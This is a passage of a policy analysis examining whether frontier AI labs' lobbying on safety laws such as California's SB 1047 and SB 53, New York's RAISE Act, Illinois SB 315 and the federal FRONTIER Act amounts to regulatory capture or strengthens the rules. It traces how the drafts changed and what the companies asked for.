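The entrenchment charge reached AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate committee. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI above some level of capability and could revoke licences. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* treated the testimony as a case of bootleggers and Baptists. OpenAI was then the market leader. Licensing goes further than compliance costs because the agency can refuse even a company that could afford them, which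 is the control over entry that Stigler described. Altman also told the senators that the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source developers, and that strict licensing should apply only above a threshold.

Developers of open-weight models doubted that any line would protect them. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that users can run the model themselves. A licence might require the developer to monitor how people use the model, or to keep its safeguards in place. A closed lab, which runs its model on its own servers, can do both. An open-weight developer often can't monitor users, and can't guarantee the safeguards because users can remove them cheaply, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. So the same condition could cost a closed lab very little and ban an open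 one, like the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* argued that the purpose was to hold back open-source competitors.

However, the safety worry about open models comes from the same feature that makes compliance impossible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a dangerous user or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). If he is right, someone with no stake in any lab could propose the same restriction for safety reasons.

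OpenAI's later conduct fits poorly with a long-term plan to use licences against rivals. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model. But a company can drop such a plan when the politics change, so the reversal doesn't settle what Altman wanted in 2023.

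The argument returned in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The chief executives of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet publicly backed open models, and their side argued that limits would hamper smaller companies, according to The Peak's *Top labs push back on open source AI*. These companies are among the world's largest and have interests of their own. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

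A less obvious restriction might come through intellectual property law. OpenAI has warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another company's model, and US officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even models that developers had built independently. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried about the effect on research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. OpenAI answered that progress in Chinese open models was no argument against openness, and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. It had not explained how open models would fit into that framework, so it was not yet clear whether the framework would exclude them.

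### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged people to take their fears about it seriously. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, the Washington Examiner reported.

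Amodei responded in a public statement that month, pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He wrote that Anthropic had backed this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

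The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most of those startups build products on Claude and don't compete with it. Anthropic could want many customers and still want few rivals, so the exemption is the stronger part of the answer.

The behaviour of the other labs also counts against Sacks's argument. If state safety laws protected big developers from startups, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed them too, but they backed the 2025 attempt in Congress to block most such laws. Even if only Anthropic stood to gain, because it already did most of what the laws would require, the rivals at a disadvantage would be other large labs, not the startups Sacks was complaining about.

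### What the thresholds show

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers with less revenue must still publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A startup that trains only small models has no duties under the law.

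In September 2025, the legislature raised SB 53's revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, lists this among several changes meant to answer opponents' concerns. The higher threshold narrowed the law, so it did less to entrench large companies. Anthropic's letter of support, which the analysis reproduces, praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

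The groups that asked California to cover small developers were critics of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that the bill left out small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The groups also wanted lower penalties and more time to fix violations, so they were hardly seeking strict rules to shut out rivals, even though their objection, taken alone, looks like an attempt to protect large companies such as Google and Meta, which belong to the second association. They could also cite the expert group that Governor Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047, which had warned that thresholds based on company size might miss important developers.

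Exempting smaller developers protects competition but may leave dangerous models unregulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. One reason, from Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is that a fixed threshold for models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. But the California committee noted that better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold. The legislature accepted some of that risk. According to the enacted text, published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though their models may one day need further legislation. A state department must review the definitions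 every year and can recommend changes.

A developer with revenue just above $500 million is in a worse position, as in the $10 million example. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of its revenue, which is unlikely to put it out of business.

The FRONTIER Act would draw the lines differently. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction in the House on 23 July 2026 and its referral to committee. Like SB 53, it starts from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

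| Group | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The revenue test for the large group works out to about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's figure. A startup that had earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would escape SB 53's main duties but not the federal ones. If complying cost $10 million a year, it would take half the startup's annual revenue but only 2.5% of its annual AI spending. Spending is the more useful comparison for a company funded by investors.

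The federal bill is therefore harder than California's law on a well-funded challenger, but it reserves its heaviest duty for the leading developers. Each group also has all the duties of the groups below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the responsible official raise the thresholds, which could release smaller developers from the law as costs change, but not lower them to cover more developers. These provisions would not suit a lab that wanted to keep startups out.

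### Telling a wish to exclude from a wish for rules

The thresholds address the complaint about startups, but a lab could still use a rule against rivals of its own size. In its letter to California, Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices the company already followed, and that without a law, labs might cut back on safety to compete. A large lab that had done less would have to catch up, while Anthropic would have to change little. Salop and Scheffman would expect a company to like such a rule. But a lab that sincerely feared a race to cut corners would also want its competitors to meet the standard it had set for itself.

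Requests for rules that would place new burdens on the lab itself reveal more about its motives. In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts that was milder than the version Anthropic had backed weeks earlier. Anthropic's version required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply, Axios reported. If Anthropic didn't already have such a testing schedule, its support would be evidence of sincerity, though weaker evidence if it expected the tests to burden OpenAI much more.

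A lab's reaction to alternatives would also help show its motive. If a legislator offered to let open-weight developers meet a safety standard through extra testing before release, instead of by keeping control of the model afterwards, a lab worried about safety should be willing to discuss whether the tests are good enough and accept them if they are, while a lab that wanted open models gone would keep finding reasons to refuse. A lab's record on exemptions would help too. Praising an exemption in a public letter is easy, so it would be useful to know whether the company asked for it before the bill was public and whether its lobbyists defended it in private.

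Internal documents would be the best evidence of a lab's motives. McDaniel and Malone could describe Philip Morris's motives because they had read its files. An email in which a lab's policy staff estimated what a clause would cost a particular competitor, and recommended supporting the clause for that reason, would support Sacks's charge far more strongly than any public endorsement.

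## The case that lab policy offices inform lawmakers and sometimes strengthen rules

Defenders of the policy offices see lobbying as a way to help legislators who already want a safety law write it well, since a legislator may have only two aides and dozens of other bills to handle. Both sets of critics see it instead as pressure that pushes legislators away from what they would otherwise have done.

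### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if lobbying is meant to change minds or buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006) built a theory around this fact in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They doubted that campaign money explains much. In one of the most careful studies they reviewed, farm groups' extra contributions around votes on the 1985 and 1990 farm bills came to only $180 and $130, implausibly low prices for a vote.

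Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators don't have time to do everything they want to do. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can give a friendly legislator's office research, ideas for amendments, speech material and information about how other members will vote. They compare this help to a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own work to use it.

Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and plans to spend 20 on an AI bill and 80 on everything else. If a lab hands over a finished analysis that saves the aides 10 hours, and the office keeps the same proportions, it would put 2 of those hours back into the bill and 8 into other issues. But if the lab's staff instead work one hour for every hour the aides work on the bill, the aides' 20 hours produce 40 hours of work, and the office has a reason to move people onto the bill from other issues.

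In this theory, the lab helps a legislator get further with an aim they already have, rather than changing their mind. A legislator who wants a strong safety law may therefore end up with a stronger one. Other outsiders can help too, and Hall and Deardorff predict that groups with no campaign money will get access if they can do useful work. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Philanthropies concerned about AI safety also fund staff in some congressional offices.

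Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said he had worked all year on SB 1047 with Anthropic, open-source advocates and others "to refine and improve the bill". He was replying to OpenAI's criticism of the bill, in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

The theory assumes that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants, because groups take public positions and lobbyists who lie lose access. That assumption failed in the Citigroup case, where Representative Kildee supported the bank's text in committee without knowing where it came from. The theory also assumes that allies share the group's objective. Wiener and Anthropic could both want a safety law but disagree about penalties, and a lab that helps draft the bill can write its own position into the text. The same kind of help is equally useful to a legislator who wants to kill the bill.

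### What the labs know

The labs' most useful contribution is knowledge of what happens inside the companies. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants the government to set binding standards, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the labs' expertise should inform federal rules, but it adds that companies that might gain from weak oversight can't be the ones to write the rules.

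For example, a legislative aide might tie a safety rule to a model's public release, without thinking to ask about powerful models that a lab uses internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would make developers report on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they offer customers.

Alibaba helped draft a mandatory Chinese national standard on labelling AI-generated content, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). This shows that companies can help write rules that bind them, but not whether Alibaba's involvement made the standard stricter or laxer.

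### Does the richer side win?

Labs have more reason to be helpful to lawmakers if money doesn't decide policy fights. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They thought earlier research relied too heavily on striking cases, so they drew a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each one to name the last issue they had worked on.

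The study covered 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and they followed each issue for about four years. They identified 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same outcome, and 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom worked in government.

The researchers scored whether each side got all, some or none of what it wanted, and compared the results with resources including lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and the number of former officials on the payroll. No correlation between an organisation's resources and its success reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared the sides on each issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, close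 to chance. But having allies such as committee chairs was associated with success on three of the four outcome measures, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory.

Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60% of the campaigns failed to change anything, partly because a well-funded campaign provokes opponents to spend money too, and partly because rich and poor groups are often on the same side. Even a campaign with no organised opposition could fail. Phone companies and consumer groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, and the House voted for abolition with only two members opposed. But the Senate ran out of time, and the next year the budget surplus disappeared and the proposal died.

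These results are a reason to doubt that Meta's $26 million a year will buy whatever law Meta wants, but they are less reassuring about AI safety. Before 2025 there was almost no American law on frontier models, so labs that wanted no law had the advantage of defending the status quo. They only had to stop a bill, as opponents of SB 1047 did. A score of all, some or none can also miss a changed definition or a smaller fine, and obscure clauses attract few opponents. Money may also have shaped existing policy before the period the researchers studied.

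Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the study with work by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls. They found that the positions of 30 leading interest groups and 10 heavily lobbying industries predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true. When rich groups oppose each other, the richer one may have little advantage, but when they agree with each other and disagree with the public, they may usually win. The labs' influence therefore depends heavily on whether they agree with each other.

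### Where the labs stood

The companies often disagreed on state safety bills. The table covers only public statements by companies and their executives. A dash marks a gap in the record and doesn't mean that the company was neutral or silent.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 2026 state bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | opposed | asked for other commitments to count as compliance | welcomed the law in 2026 | supported Illinois SB 315; endorsed the milder Massachusetts version |
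| Anthropic | asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | endorsed | policy chief criticised the bill | supported Illinois SB 315; backed the stricter Massachusetts version |
| Google | opposed unless amended | — | — | — |
| Meta | opposed | called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | — | — |
| Microsoft | wrote to lawmakers about it | — | — | — |
| xAI | supported | — | — | — |

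Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, counts Anthropic among SB 1047's eventual supporters. This slightly overstates the company's support, since its letter to Governor Newsom said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company wasn't certain. Company letters can also leave out a lot. Google, Meta and Microsoft all wrote at length to lawmakers about SB 1047 but said little about its protections for whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

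OpenAI's position moved the most. In an August 2025 letter signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that the EU's code of practice already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and asked him to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called the company's professed interest in harmony disingenuous and suspected that it mainly wanted fewer bills, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. By July 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, was welcoming the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps towards a national standard. Praise for an enacted law is weaker evidence than support while legislators are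 still deciding.

Trade associations sometimes took a harder line than their members did in their own names. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and several other groups urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 even after its final amendments, according to R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. The next year, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53. Meta spoke favorably of SB 53 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which it belongs, had opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. That association and Tech:NYC, another group with Google and Meta among its members, also opposed the RAISE Act. An association may speak for the members who care most, so its opposition is not enough to show that Google or Meta opposed a bill.

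### Anthropic's argument for staying in front

Anthropic defends its position near the front of AI development partly by pointing to the influence this brings. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Officials listen more to a company with leading models, because it knows what they can do and can show that a safeguard is practical.
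3. Anthropic will use that attention to ask for stronger rules than its rivals would.

The argument also depends on the better rules doing more good than Anthropic's participation in the race does harm. The lobbying record can't settle that, but it is relevant to the third step.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed transparency duties for the largest developers as an interim measure. The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 went much further. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in well-funded companies with little revenue. Anthropic has also drafted its own bill.

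These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months. Within six months of enactment, they would have to start using an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review. Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue, whereas SB 53 sets a fixed cap.

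The framework also calls for an eventual way to block or deter dangerous models, but it lists options instead of recommending one. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one suggested safeguard, the agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. An agency that distrusted a favourable evaluation would then have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access.

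Even so, Dario Amodei's plan goes further than OpenAI's proposal of the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block deployment. Amodei compared his plan to aircraft inspections by the Federal Aviation Administration, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The comparison is also a warning, because the agency left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own staff.

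The timing makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge. That June, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to prefer a law with court review and equal treatment to case-by-case decisions by officials. The proposal may still be sincere, but Anthropic gave up less by asking for a government power to block models when the government was already doing so informally.

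### Rules that match what labs already do

Critics reply that labs endorse rules that require almost nothing new of them. Transformer noted that most large developers already shared the safety policies and model reports that SB 53 requires, though inconsistently. In explaining its endorsement, Anthropic praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. Wiener had defended the tougher SB 1047 by saying it required the large labs to do the testing they had already promised.

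Evidence supports Anthropic's argument that labs might cut back on safety without a law. ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a similar retreat. But SB 53 offers limited protection against such retreats. A large developer must follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The critics are therefore largely right about SB 53, since it makes a retreat visible but doesn't forbid it.

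*The MisAnthropic Statement* is the sharpest public version of this distrust. It came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and accused the company of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. All three people who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* signed.

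*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers base the charge about pledges on Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The charge about lobbying is much vaguer, because the statement names no bill or clause. The signatories may not mean the same thing by it. They include the founder of PauseAI, who might find the rules Anthropic supports too weak, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, who might think the same rules shut out competitors. Some signatories also have their own business interests. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, for example, hosts open models. The statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds little to what is known about the company's lobbying.

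### Did the company back a new cost?

The Massachusetts bills raise the question of whether a lab backed a duty that would place a new burden on it, and the same test can be applied to the other bills. The lab should have supported the duty while the bill was pending and its outcome was still open. The duty should also go beyond what the lab already did and not fall mainly on its rivals.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 mostly fails this test because, by Anthropic's own account, the bill formalised existing practice. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, and a lab that had fought to keep that requirement would have passed the test. The legislature had removed the requirement by the time Anthropic endorsed the bill.

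Illinois is a better example for the labs. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That goes further than the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the legislature, Springfield Business Journal reported, while TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An annual audit costs money and could expose failures, so both labs accepted a real burden. The burden is limited, though, because the auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains, and a developer that expects a difficult audit can write easier ones.

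Anthropic's June framework would burden the company much more, but publishing a proposal commits it to very little. Lobbying for a blocking power in a particular bill would be stronger evidence, especially if the sponsor offered to drop that power.

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, also supported a bill that would have required new work from his company. When he endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, xAI had not published a safety framework. Musk had called for AI regulation for years, but he was also suing OpenAI and may have welcomed a law that burdened it. Support for a rule that would create work for a company therefore doesn't establish the company's motive.

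Passing the test also doesn't prove that a lab strengthened the rule. In Illinois, that depends on whether the audit requirement would have survived if OpenAI and Anthropic had joined TechNet in opposing it. It might have, since the bill passed with broad support from both parties. But it was harder for TechNet to argue that audits were unworkable when two of the companies facing them had agreed to them.

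## How the state safety bills changed between drafts

Comparing successive drafts of the state bills with the companies' letters shows which requests lawmakers granted. The evidence is strongest for SB 1047, because Anthropic's full list of requests became public, and weakest for New York's RAISE Act, because the governor's office negotiated the final terms in private.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's 15 requests

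The July 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test a model and prevent catastrophic harm. It let the state sue for large penalties if a developer fell short of the bill's standards, even if nobody had been harmed. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance on those standards.

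On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its letter, to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, listed six main changes and nine minor ones. The company objected above all to penalties before any harm. It argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions worked, and that its own safety policy had turned out to be ambiguous the first time it applied the policy to a product. It proposed a different design:

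1. Developers publish a protocol but decide for themselves what goes into it.
2. Before a catastrophe happens or is imminent, the state enforces only publication and honesty.
3. If a catastrophe does happen and a poor protocol contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else misused the model.

Senator Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August, 23 days after Anthropic's letter. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Comparing the letter with this overview suggests that Anthropic got three of its 15 requests in full and seven in part.

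The amendments made three changes that Anthropic had asked for. They removed the penalty of perjury for false statements of compliance, dropped a rule that made developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices, and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care.

The partial concessions were often smaller than they look. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic wanted, but gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, along with a new power to issue binding rules for auditors. Anthropic had also asked for a clearer threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It proposed that fine-tuning create new duties only if it cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, but the amended bill set a flat $10 million threshold. For a model that had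 cost $500 million, Anthropic's version would have exempted fine-tuning that cost less than $50 million.

Wiener limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state punish a developer that failed to publish a protocol or lied about it. By Calvin's account, the amended bill allowed civil penalties against developers only when a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask a court for an order enforcing any part of the bill.

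The bill kept three provisions that Anthropic had asked to change: the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, broad whistleblower protections and a duty on cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Calvin's overview doesn't mention Anthropic's remaining two requests, on outside testing and military uses.

Wiener said the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had requested, but "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The following week, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Sponsors rarely credit a company so openly, which makes SB 1047 the best-documented case of a lab changing a safety bill. But Calvin also credited academics, open-source developers and start-ups,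 some of whom had made the same requests as Anthropic. Start-ups, for example, had also objected to uniform pricing.

### OpenAI's letter and the veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons, because its agencies had the expertise, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not propose different wording for any clause. Wiener replied that the company had failed to criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI mentioned months of discussions with Wiener's staff, so it may have asked for changes privately. But it sent the letter six days after the amendments, so the letter can't have caused them.

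When he vetoed the bill on 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument against it, so OpenAI's opposition may not help explain the veto. He said he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He objected instead that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while the bill imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He also worried about curtailing innovation.

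Newsom's complaint about size fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That bill also uses computing power to determine which models it covers, and it exempts companies with less revenue from most of its duties. He may have cared less about the threshold once the duties were lighter, or he may have cared mainly about the burden on the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto because Newsom regarded technology as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

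OpenAI was also one of many opponents. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had set out her concerns to Wiener in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California took the unusual step of urging a veto, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged one on 22 August. Newsom would have faced heavy pressure from his own party and from business even if OpenAI had stayed silent.

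### SB 53 between July and September 2025

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its advice. At its hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added requirements that developers report imminent threats within 24 hours and, from 2030, hire an outside auditor every year. The 2030 start was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also exempted developers with revenue below $100 million to spare start-ups.

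By 5 September, the bill no longer required the audits. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These included the higher revenue threshold and the cut in the maximum penalty to $1 million.

How much the bill weakened depends on which draft the signed law is compared with. The 8 July draft required no audits and left the size of the penalty blank, so the signed law was no weaker than that draft on audits and set an amount for the penalty. The committee added an audit requirement eight days later, and the signed law dropped this major safeguard. The committee's version is the better baseline for studying the opposition's influence because it shows what legislators were willing to require before the last round of bargaining, although the committee may have added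 audits expecting to trade them away.

A less noticeable change concerned stolen models. The July text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the signed law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The state may therefore learn about a theft only when it is too late to prevent the harm. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

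The July text would also have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. The signed law instead has them send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials still learn about the risk, but outside researchers can't check the developers' reasoning.

One change made the bill stricter. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, questioned that figure at a hearing, and the September text lowered it to 50.

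Most of the cutting happened out of public view. The Assembly Appropriations Committee decides in private which bills go forward at the end of a session, and on 29 August it advanced SB 53 with amendments that weakened it. More amendments followed a week later. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the discussions had involved the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

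SB 53 nevertheless resembles the design Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. Large developers publish a safety framework whose contents they mostly choose, and the state punishes them for failing to follow it or for misleading the public. The bill also gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047. It was already in the draft of 8 July, so anyone comparing only the 2025 drafts would miss the match with Anthropic's earlier request.

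SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal but is weaker in that it leaves out the third part, shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. The working group had independently favoured transparency too, so Wiener may have chosen it partly for that reason.

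In August 2025, OpenAI asked that developers be allowed to meet California's requirements by following European or federal commitments. It got a small part of this. The September text lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of California's incident-reporting requirement. European rules don't qualify, and the provision has little effect unless suitable federal rules exist.

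### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but much of the bargaining came later, through a procedure called a chapter amendment. This is a change that the governor and legislature agree on as a condition of signing and enact afterwards. It works like this:

1. Both houses pass a bill. The governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto it.
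2. The governor's office negotiates changes with the bill's sponsors. Neither side has to publish drafts or say who suggested a change, and the possibility of a veto gives the governor the stronger hand.
3. The governor signs the original bill and issues a memo that describes the agreed changes in general terms.
4. In the new year, the sponsors introduce the agreed text as a separate bill. Both houses must pass it and the governor must sign it. If they don't, the original text takes effect.

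The sponsors could abandon the deal after step 3 and keep the stronger law, but a governor would then have little reason to trust them on their next bill.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, and its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, introduced the agreed amendment on 8 January 2026. The San Francisco Public Press (2026), whose account is openly critical of the industry, found that the amendment was more than twice as long as the law it replaced. Large sections came from California's SB 53, and the industry-friendly provisions were about 95% identical to that bill's text.

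The original act banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed this ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also limited the act to companies with revenue above $500 million, whereas coverage under the original depended on how much developers spent on training. The start date moved from March 2026 to January 2027.

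New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. But the amendment copied California's narrower definition of an incident, so developers would report most events only after they had caused harm. Gounardes had written the original clause to cover the theft of model weights before anyone got hurt. California had adopted the weaker definition four months earlier, in the last days of its session.

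Hochul announced that the deal would also create an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which the original act had not provided for.

Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. He also described "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the act. Another group supported by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline.

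Investors campaigned hard and Governor Hochul demanded changes they would have liked, but this doesn't establish that the campaign changed her mind. She may have wanted a law that matched California's because it would be easier for companies to follow and for the states to defend. The act's supporters also gave her money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that attracted AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and from the head of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the act.

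### Two bills in Illinois

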